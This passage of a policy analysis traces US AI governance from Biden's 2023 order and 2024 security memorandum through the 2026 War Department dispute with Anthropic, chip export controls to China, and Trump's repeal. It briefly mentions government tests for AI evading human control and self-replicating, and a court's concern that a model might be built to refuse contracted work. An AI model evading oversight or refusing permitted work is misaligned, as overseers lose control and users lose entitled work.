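The House Oversight Committee majority's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO* (2024) also called the order a threat to American leadership in AI. This is a weak objection if it concerns the work of reporting. The bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or two months of one employee's time. The risk to trade secrets was more serious. The bureau promised confidentiality but admitted that the information would be "extremely sensitive", and asked for advice on how to store it.

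Others thought Biden had done too little. Scharre had already called for binding rules, and a duty to report test results doesn't set a standard that models must meet. Kelly answered that the technology was changing too fast for fixed rules, that a body without regulatory powers could work more easily with companies, and that companies had their own reasons to be safe, because an accident could set back the whole industry. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) later added that rushing models to market without adequate review scares away customers.

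These replies work when a company's interests match the public's. They are much weaker when a competitor is about to release first, which is when a lead is supposed to help. A legal defence of Biden is more convincing. A president can tell agencies to use the powers Congress has given them, but he generally can't create a licensing system for a new industry by himself. Biden's administration said it would pursue bipartisan legislation, and Congress passed no law on frontier models.

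### Why one signature could undo it

The same limit on presidential power made the order easy to remove. It only instructed Biden's own departments, so Trump could revoke it on his own. He did so on 20 January 2025, in an order that cancelled many of Biden's. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the federal code, records the AI order as item "ggg", the fifty-ninth on the list.

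A final reporting rule would have lasted longer. An agency that wants to repeal a regulation usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that can hold up in court. But the bureau took more than ten months to propose its rule, and the comment period ended on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. That November, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI law tracker AGORA, still listed the rule as a proposal, and the Commerce Department never finalized it.

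Some of the work survived. The institute continued under a new name, although Trump told officials to review everything done under the old order, according to the Federal Register (2025). The promises of July 2023 also stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues noted. They outlasted the compulsory reporting duty even though nobody could enforce them.

### Applying the five questions

Neither the commitments nor the order required companies to delay a release. The institute fitted its tests into the time companies gave it before release and had no power to require more.

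The reporting duty required developers only to disclose what they were doing. Testing a model before release, which could have delayed them, remained voluntary.

The government paid for some safety work. The institute's $10 million was about 0.3% of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The published tests dealt mostly with misuse, but the tests of whether a model could improve other AI systems are also relevant to loss of control. The order listed the evasion of human control among its three examples of serious risk and called for information from companies about self-replication.

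In the order, Biden told the government to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors". This might have started a conversation, but he did not propose that the United States, China or anyone else limit AI development.

Biden's officials did well to present leadership as a reason for safeguards. Kelly called the United States the clear leader in AI innovation and said that it could be "an equal leader in AI safety". The Bureau of Industry and Security presented even the reporting requirement as a way of "furthering America's technological leadership". Their opponents in the House used the same goal to argue against the requirement. Both parties agreed that America had to lead, so the case for the order depended on whether its safeguards helped America do so, and the next president did not think they did.

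## The 2024 national security memorandum and limits on government use

Biden's 2023 order left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate memorandum, which he signed on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. A national security memorandum is a president's instruction to the departments that handle defence, intelligence and diplomacy. Like an executive order, it needs no vote in Congress. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden set three aims:

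1. The United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. The government should use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards.
3. The United States should work with its allies on international rules for AI.

Biden intended these aims to support one another. American companies would build the best models, the government would test them and use them within published limits, and American diplomats would promote similar limits abroad. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* called the memorandum by far the most comprehensive account yet of American national security policy on AI. The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long and focused on frontier models. It never mentioned China by name, though CSIS thought most of the text was about outcompeting China.

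### Safety as a reason to move faster

Biden wrote that giving up the technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". He also wrote that American leadership lets like-minded countries work together against misuse and accidents and prioritize vital research. This comes close to the argument that a lead makes room for caution, but he did not suggest that anyone should slow down while the country was ahead. He mentioned a "head start" without saying how large it was, and warned that competitors might soon spend more on research than American developers could without government help.

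Biden's officials argued that safety work would speed up the government's own use of AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, worried that the country had the best AI and wasn't using it. In the speech announcing the memorandum, he said that a country could have "the best team" and still lose by leaving it off the field. He argued that safety work would help because "uncertainty breeds caution", and officials who doubt a system are slow to try it. CSIS added that staff who don't know which uses of AI are forbidden may avoid AI altogether for fear of breaking a rule, so a clear list of forbidden uses can speed up adoption of the rest.

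The 2021 commission had reasoned in much the same way, and the argument is correct but incomplete. Sullivan treated caution as a problem that testing would solve. But if a test shows that a system can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, the army should become more cautious and slow its adoption. An official who values testing only because it speeds adoption has no reason to want that result.

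### People, power and secrets

Much of the memorandum was about extending the American lead in AI. Biden declared bringing in foreigners with AI skills a national security priority, and told three departments to use every legal power they had to do so quickly. He also ordered studies of the AI labor market and of the sources of American companies' advantage.

The Energy Department was to test ways to train and run very large models across separate computing sites. A pilot programme would continue to lend computing power to universities, nonprofits and independent researchers. Biden told his chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permitting for data centres, clean power plants and transmission lines. Sullivan said the country might have to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts within a few years or risk falling behind. CSIS put total American generating capacity at 1,250 gigawatts,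 so adding 200 would be a 16% increase. It read the word "coordinate" as a tacit admission that Congress, the states and local governments held much of the necessary authority.

Biden also wanted to protect "critical technical artifacts", meaning anything that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to copy or use a model. The main example is a model's weights. A White House fact sheet said that spying on rivals' operations against American AI companies would become a top-tier intelligence priority, and that the government would warn the companies. CSIS pointed out that spending tens of billions of dollars on frontier models makes little sense if China can steal them cheaply. It cited a break-in at Nvidia, reported in 2022, in which criminals took chip designs and the passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

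Better security helps protect both the American lead and safety. A thief who copies the weights of the best American model catches up at once, and can then remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. The other measures would mostly have helped American developers go faster.

### Testing for weapons risks

Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI developers, and gave other agencies the tests that need secret information. A company can check its model's answers about published chemistry, but it can't easily check whether an answer about bomb design matches classified information, because the company doesn't have that information. The main tasks, according to AGORA's copy of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), are listed below, with dates calculated from the number of days Biden allowed.

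| Risk | Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | National Security Agency | Develop fast classified tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Seek to develop fast tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Finish first tests of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
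| Several, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting maliciously on their own | AI Safety Institute | Test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperate | 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan future classified tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Energy Department | Start a pilot project able to run such tests | 21 July 2025 |

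The tests for nuclear risks were to cover each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after changes that might bring out more of its abilities. Testing changed models matters because someone who steals a model, or downloads one whose weights are public, can make the same changes.

Biden defined AI safety to include accidents and "unintended behavior" as well as malicious use. The institute also had to check whether a model could automate building other dangerous models. The testing programme therefore addressed some concerns about loss of control, although most of it dealt with weapons that people might make.

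All testing was voluntary for the companies. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it would tell the developer and recommend precautions, but the developer could still release the model. Every deadline in the table fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Under Biden, the institute was already testing some models before their release, but Trump's officials would decide whether to complete or drop the rest of the programme.

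### What agencies could not do with AI

On the same day, officials published the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI inside national security systems, such as the computers that agencies use for intelligence work or for commanding forces. It contained nine prohibitions, including bans on using AI to:

- track people solely because they exercise rights such as free speech
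- infer a person's religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some of these prohibitions were narrower than they looked. The ban on tracking people "solely" for protesting would not apply if an agency had a second reason to track them. Another prohibition covered using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal.

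A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt if they took precautions. These included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites itself and spreads without human oversight. Before such a use, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and risks, check the data, test the system in realistic conditions, and train its operators, including in how to avoid trusting the system too much. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the tests showed that it worked and that its risks were under control.

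The memorandum's precautions were the strongest restraint in Biden's national security policy on AI because they could delay or stop the use of a system, but they applied only to the government's own use. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive any of them for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following them would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days, and the larger agencies had to publish how many they had granted. These were sensible checks against abuse, but all of them depended on officials in the same administration.

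The list of forbidden uses did not include autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans as such, two uses that later caused a major dispute. The White House left autonomous weapons to an existing Defense Department directive. An agency could still use AI to analyse large amounts of data about Americans if it had a lawful purpose and took any precautions that applied.

The framework was also easy to change, because a committee of deputy department heads could amend it without Congress. CSIS gave this as one reason it was published separately from the memorandum. Rules for a fast-moving technology need frequent updates, but the committee could use the same procedure to loosen them.

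### Talks with China in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on the risks but announced no agreement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. CSIS thought human control of nuclear weapons decisions had probably come up.

On 16 November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2021 commission had asked for this kind of pledge, and the White House had put the same rule in its own framework three weeks earlier. The two leading AI powers had agreed on a limit on using AI, but the agreement did not restrict how fast either of them developed it.

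Wider diplomacy had done a little more to bring countries together. According to the White House, 56 countries had signed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and China had co-sponsored the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed unanimously. In the memorandum, Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms, including guidance on dealing with competitors. That deadline also fell in Trump's term.

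### "Speed wins"

In September 2025 Trump signed an order letting the Defense Department also call itself the Department of War. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, so he was saying directly that some failures of control were acceptable for the sake of speed.

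He argued that commercial models were improving so quickly that a military using old ones would waste the country's main advantage. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main test for choosing suppliers. He also wanted to give three million staff access to AI, and to use AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead up to an attack. Under his plan, small teams would experiment, fail early and learn faster than an enemy could adapt.

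Hegseth's argument has some merit, because soldiers can die when a useful system arrives late, and officials following a peacetime approval process may overlook those deaths because nobody can trace them to the paperwork. But he gave no evidence on how large either risk was, and his comparison would justify less caution no matter how unreliable the models were. He ordered officials to measure how fast they deployed systems, how much people used them and how they affected missions, but he did not ask for a specific measure of how often the systems failed.

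Sullivan had said that testing would speed up adoption, but Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the blockers. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not written into a statute, which included the precautions in Biden's framework. He also told his chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance at the department into line with the new strategy. The weakness in defending safety as a way to go faster was that officials who think it slows them down can drop it.

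The strategy also now defined the lead by military adoption rather than by the quality of American models. Hegseth wrote of the military's lead over its adversaries in "integrating this technology". A military can lose that lead just by taking longer to test systems, even when its country's models are far ahead.

### The dispute over usage limits

Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services. Anthropic's contracts did not allow every lawful use. Its terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as Judge Rita Lin recounted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had not treated these terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force, and in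 July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all of its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each:

- *Surveillance.* The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Powerful AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which existing law was not written to prevent.
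- *Autonomous weapons.* Amodei accepted that weapons which choose and attack targets without a human might one day be vital to defence. But he said that current models were not reliable enough, and that the department had turned down an offer to work together on improving them.

The department objected mainly to a company having any say in how the military used its technology. The news site Common Dreams quoted the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as calling access for all lawful purposes a "simple, commonsense request" and saying no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called it in real time to ask. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. Amodei told the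 department that the company had no objection to that use.

Parnell's point is serious, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But "lawful" is a low standard when the law is out of date, and officials could change or waive most of the 2024 limits on their own. A supplier's contract was one of the few limits the government could not change alone.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions. Amodei noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated its product as essential. Biden had used the same act to make companies report their safety tests, so Huddleston's 2024 warning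 that such powers pass to people with other aims looks well founded.

After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, giving departments such as War up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts, and that Anthropic would sue.

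Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two supply chain laws. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Officials had also kept negotiating after the designation, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

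*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, replied that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to that view. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the court ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and within the contract.

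Lin's finding that Anthropic can't alter an installed model does not fully answer this, since the company could train a future one to refuse. But the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it and could reject one that refused. The department could protect itself without the label, at least against refusals its tests would reveal. The appeals ruling let it keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked on 13 October for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November.

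### The five questions, before and after

| Question | Biden's memorandum and framework | War Department, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government accept a delay? | Not to a model's release. Agencies had to test high-impact AI before using it | No. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days |
| Did it bind developers? | No. Testing was voluntary | Yes, but against safety limits: contracts had to allow any lawful use |
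| Did it pay for safety work? | Biden told eight agencies to give safety research priority, but provided no new money | Hegseth named no money for it in the strategy |
| Did it offer a rival mutual restraint? | Yes, on nuclear launch decisions | Not in the strategy |
| Did officials use the lead as a reason to remove rules? | Only in part. Biden cited it for faster permits and purchasing, and also for safeguards | Yes. Hegseth cited the race when he told officials to remove barriers |

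Even if Lin's ruling survives, the government can refuse to buy from a company that limits how the military uses its models. If it does, only companies willing to lose those sales would keep such limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers, and that none of them had ever raised the same concerns.

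## Controls on chip exports to China

Export controls are the main tool the US uses to increase its AI lead by slowing China down. They bar companies from selling advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers without a licence from the Commerce Department. The controls are legally binding, unlike the safety tests and promises of the Biden years, which companies could decline.

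### Why the government controls chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the fullest official explanation for controlling chips. A model's design and code are often public or fairly easy for a rival to work out, and its weights are files that a thief can copy and send anywhere at once. But training takes large clusters of advanced chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship and install.

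Very few companies can make such chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States can restrict sales of chips made in Taiwan because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools.

Hardware is easier to control than software, but Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips. The bureau noted that Chinese companies had bought them through subsidiaries in other countries. A company can also rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet, so the chips never enter China.

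### How a licence rule works

An exporter has to check how powerful a chip is, where it is going and who will use it. The bureau measures power by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold. The H200 does about 990 trillion, so it scores around 15,800.

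To stop buyers from linking many small, efficient chips to get the same power, the bureau also controls chips with a TPP score of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" is at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. A second, lower tier starts at a score of 2,400 for less dense chips. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, for Chinese customers.

If a chip exceeds the export-control thresholds, the exporter must apply for a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application without presuming refusal. A president can therefore allow or block exports without changing the thresholds, by telling officials to review applications differently.

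### "As large of a lead as possible"

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, delivered on 16 September 2022, Sullivan (2022) said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. He said the government's earlier "sliding scale" approach, under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors, no longer suited the times. His reasons were national security, economic strength and preventing rivals from using American technology against the United States or their own people. He also said that sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces. His examples of important technologies were advanced processors and memory chips, not AI models, and he gave no figure for the lead and did not mention AI safety.

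The first controls followed in October, when the bureau required licences to send China advanced chips and the machines for making them. It expected Chinese military and intelligence services to use AI for faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, weapons design and mass surveillance.

These controls covered only chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau changed the thresholds to cover those versions. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. It extended licence requirements for chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 the bureau added the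 fast memory that AI chips depend on to the controls.

### The worldwide rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions.

| Destination | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Companies based there could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow the rules |
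| China and other arms-embargoed countries | Existing strict controls stayed in place |
| Everywhere else | Small orders were exempt, larger ones counted towards a national limit for 2025 to 2027, and approved data centres could get more |

The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced models, unless a developer had made them public. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet. Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in America or with its closest allies, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*.

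A senior White House official told reporters that estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, "and so every minute counts" (Defense One, 2025). The official treated this lead as a reason to hurry, though its upper estimate, 18 months, is well within the range that Anthropic later said would give democracies room to be careful.

Chip companies opposed the Biden administration's 2025 export rule. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected to its global restrictions and "onerous" licensing. He warned of lasting damage to American competitiveness if the country ceded markets to rivals, according to IndustryWeek's *US Announces New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports*.

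Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one, but for a long time it did not decide what the replacement would contain. Quartz (2026) reported that some Chinese AI companies may have used the gap to buy advanced Nvidia chips through overseas subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling exporters that such sales still needed a licence. It said this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed.

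### Selling the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, which stopped the trade. In July the administration reversed this and promised licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that month that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China.

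Sullivan, by then out of office, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the H20 decision was his main concern about Trump's AI policy. He said that the administration had just published a plan to deny China high-end computing power, and that the decision did the opposite.

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips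 remained under the old policy.

To qualify, an exporter had to certify that:

- sales to China would not delay any order from an American customer or take factory capacity needed for American chips
- total shipments of the product to China would be no more than half of those to American customers
- the buyer would screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory would test the chips in the United States.

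Because of the testing requirement, TSMC's chips had to enter the United States before going on to China, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they arrived. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why Trump's officials collected the money as an import duty.

The bureau said it wanted to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is a much lower aim than keeping as large a lead as possible, since it allows China to come close. Trump had gone back to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

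On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require licences for certain chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years and let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales. At the Commerce Department, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted anonymously in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

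### What China bought

In late February an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July deliveries were still negligible, although more buyers had licences (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

By then the obstacle was largely the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it began to allow imports of limited numbers of H200s, case by case. Most of the chips each company was allowed under American licenses still had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

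The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, published the normally confidential licence records on 19 November. They covered both Nvidia and AMD.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sales that companies asked to make | 3.4 million |
| Sales that the bureau approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
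| H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained in recent months | About 10,000 each |

The first two figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), and the last two from Reuters reports that AsiaOne carried. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the War Department lists as Chinese military companies. Nvidia had permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AMD could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

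The gap between approvals and deliveries greatly affects training speed. A company that linked 75,000 H200s and ran them at 40% of full speed could perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in about 39 days. With 10,000, it would need nearly ten months. The licences would therefore have let several Chinese companies train very large models quickly, but for most of 2026 China's own government prevented this.

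On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter ending 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent. A 25% tariff on that quarter's sales would have brought the government at most $600 million.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

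Two days after Kress spoke, new controls on renting chips took effect. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, counting linked data centres together. Operators already above it had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The government also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it thought buyers there might pass them on. American-owned buyers in those countries were exempt.

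A total processing performance of twelve million is only about 760 H200s. At 40% of full speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers a lot of ordinary commercial computing as well as frontier training.

The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The administration had licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for delivery to China but was now restricting Chinese companies' use of much smaller numbers abroad. One possible defence is that it could set conditions on a licensed sale but had little idea who was renting which chips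 in Malaysia.

### Do sales extend the lead or shorten it?

AI developers write their software for particular chips, and once they have built their tools around Nvidia's, switching is slow and expensive. Supporters of sales to China argue that if Chinese developers stay on American chips, Chinese chipmakers lose the customers and income they need to improve, and American companies can spend the revenue on their next generation of chips. A ban, they say, gives Huawei a protected home market. They conclude that selling a good but older chip keeps China dependent and preserves American leadership for longer.

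Critics reply that Chinese developers are short of training compute, so each chip helps them catch up now. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Kessler that licensing the H200 was part of a pattern that "undercuts our nation's security", in a letter published by Meeks's office. Lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January House hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned against giving China wider access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

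Both sides want most of the world to run on American chips and AI, but they disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to China. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted this for other countries, with security conditions to keep the chips from reaching China.

The events of 2026 count against the case for selling chips to China, though not completely. Beijing's decision to hold back imports suggests that it also believed American chips would make Chinese companies dependent and weaken its own chipmakers. But that belief led it to limit purchases, and a strategy of dependence can't work on a government that anticipates it and refuses to go along. China could import enough chips to relieve its worst shortages while still protecting Huawei. Timing also favours the critics of sales, because a chip can train models from the day it is installed, while dependence would benefit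 the United States only over many years, if at all. Anyone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive in AI should care much more about the chips' immediate use in training.

### Did officials want the time for safety?

A government that valued its AI lead mainly as time for safety work would have a strong reason not to sell China chips that would help it catch up, because the sales would use up some of that time without advancing safety work. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China is therefore some evidence that he did not value the lead mainly for this reason.

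This evidence is fairly weak on its own, because the sales served other aims. They brought in money, helped a very large American company and eased relations with Xi during trade talks. An official who accepted the dependence argument might even have expected the sales to lengthen the lead. The licence conditions are better evidence. The bureau protected American customers' supply and made buyers screen remote users, but it did not ask any Chinese company to test its models for dangerous abilities or to limit what it trained. China badly needed the chips, so the government could have tried to bargain for such restraint in return.

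Refusing to sell chips to China doesn't prove an interest in AI safety. Biden's officials gave military and human rights reasons for the 2022 controls, and Meeks and Warren cited national security. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he took the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously but found such existential questions "too imponderable at the moment", and preferred to work on nearer risks such as cyberattacks. The controls also did not limit how fast American companies could train or release models.

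Officials linked the controls to gaining time for safety work at least once, in the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The bureau listed four benefits of spreading advanced AI abroad in stages. The second was time to understand each generation's risks more fully, and for "the development of safety mitigations", before the most advanced weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. This is close to the argument that a lead gives time for safety, but it applied only to the technology's spread abroad. American developers could still release a model at home, or sell access to it worldwide over the internet, whenever they liked.

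The government never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on model weights. The same document restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

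## The 2025 repeal and the AI Action Plan

While the US used chip controls to slow China down, Trump tried to speed up American companies by removing rules at home. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and on 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Biden had counted safeguards as part of leadership, but Trump's order mentioned safety only in the title of the order he had revoked.

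Trump justified the repeal by saying that some existing policies were barriers to innovation and that American AI had to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" if the country was to keep its lead. He did not name a company or a model that Biden's order had held back. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, objected instead that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection is more convincing. The reporting duty took up little of a company's time, but Biden's White House had described its voluntary commitments as a first step towards binding ones, so developers had good reason to expect stricter rules.

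The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one, and to suspend, revise or cancel anything that might hinder American dominance in AI. If an agency could not cancel a measure immediately, it had in the meantime to grant every exemption the law allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

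Trump initially kept one of Biden's AI orders, which Biden had signed on 14 January 2025 to speed up the building of data centres and power plants. Trump replaced it on 23 July, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said the United States led in AI and the administration planned to keep it that way. He attributed the lead to an open regulatory environment, which he said had encouraged American companies to experiment and invest.

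Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", the Washington Times (2025) reported. He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. According to RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), he also said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters" and the focus now had to be on opportunity. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

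Vance argued that restricting AI would unfairly help established companies. His example was European privacy law, which he said left small firms to choose between endless legal bills and blocking European users. He had a point about rules with high fixed costs, but the reporting duty that Trump had just repealed applied to 15 companies at most, and hardly any start-up could have afforded to do the work that triggered it.

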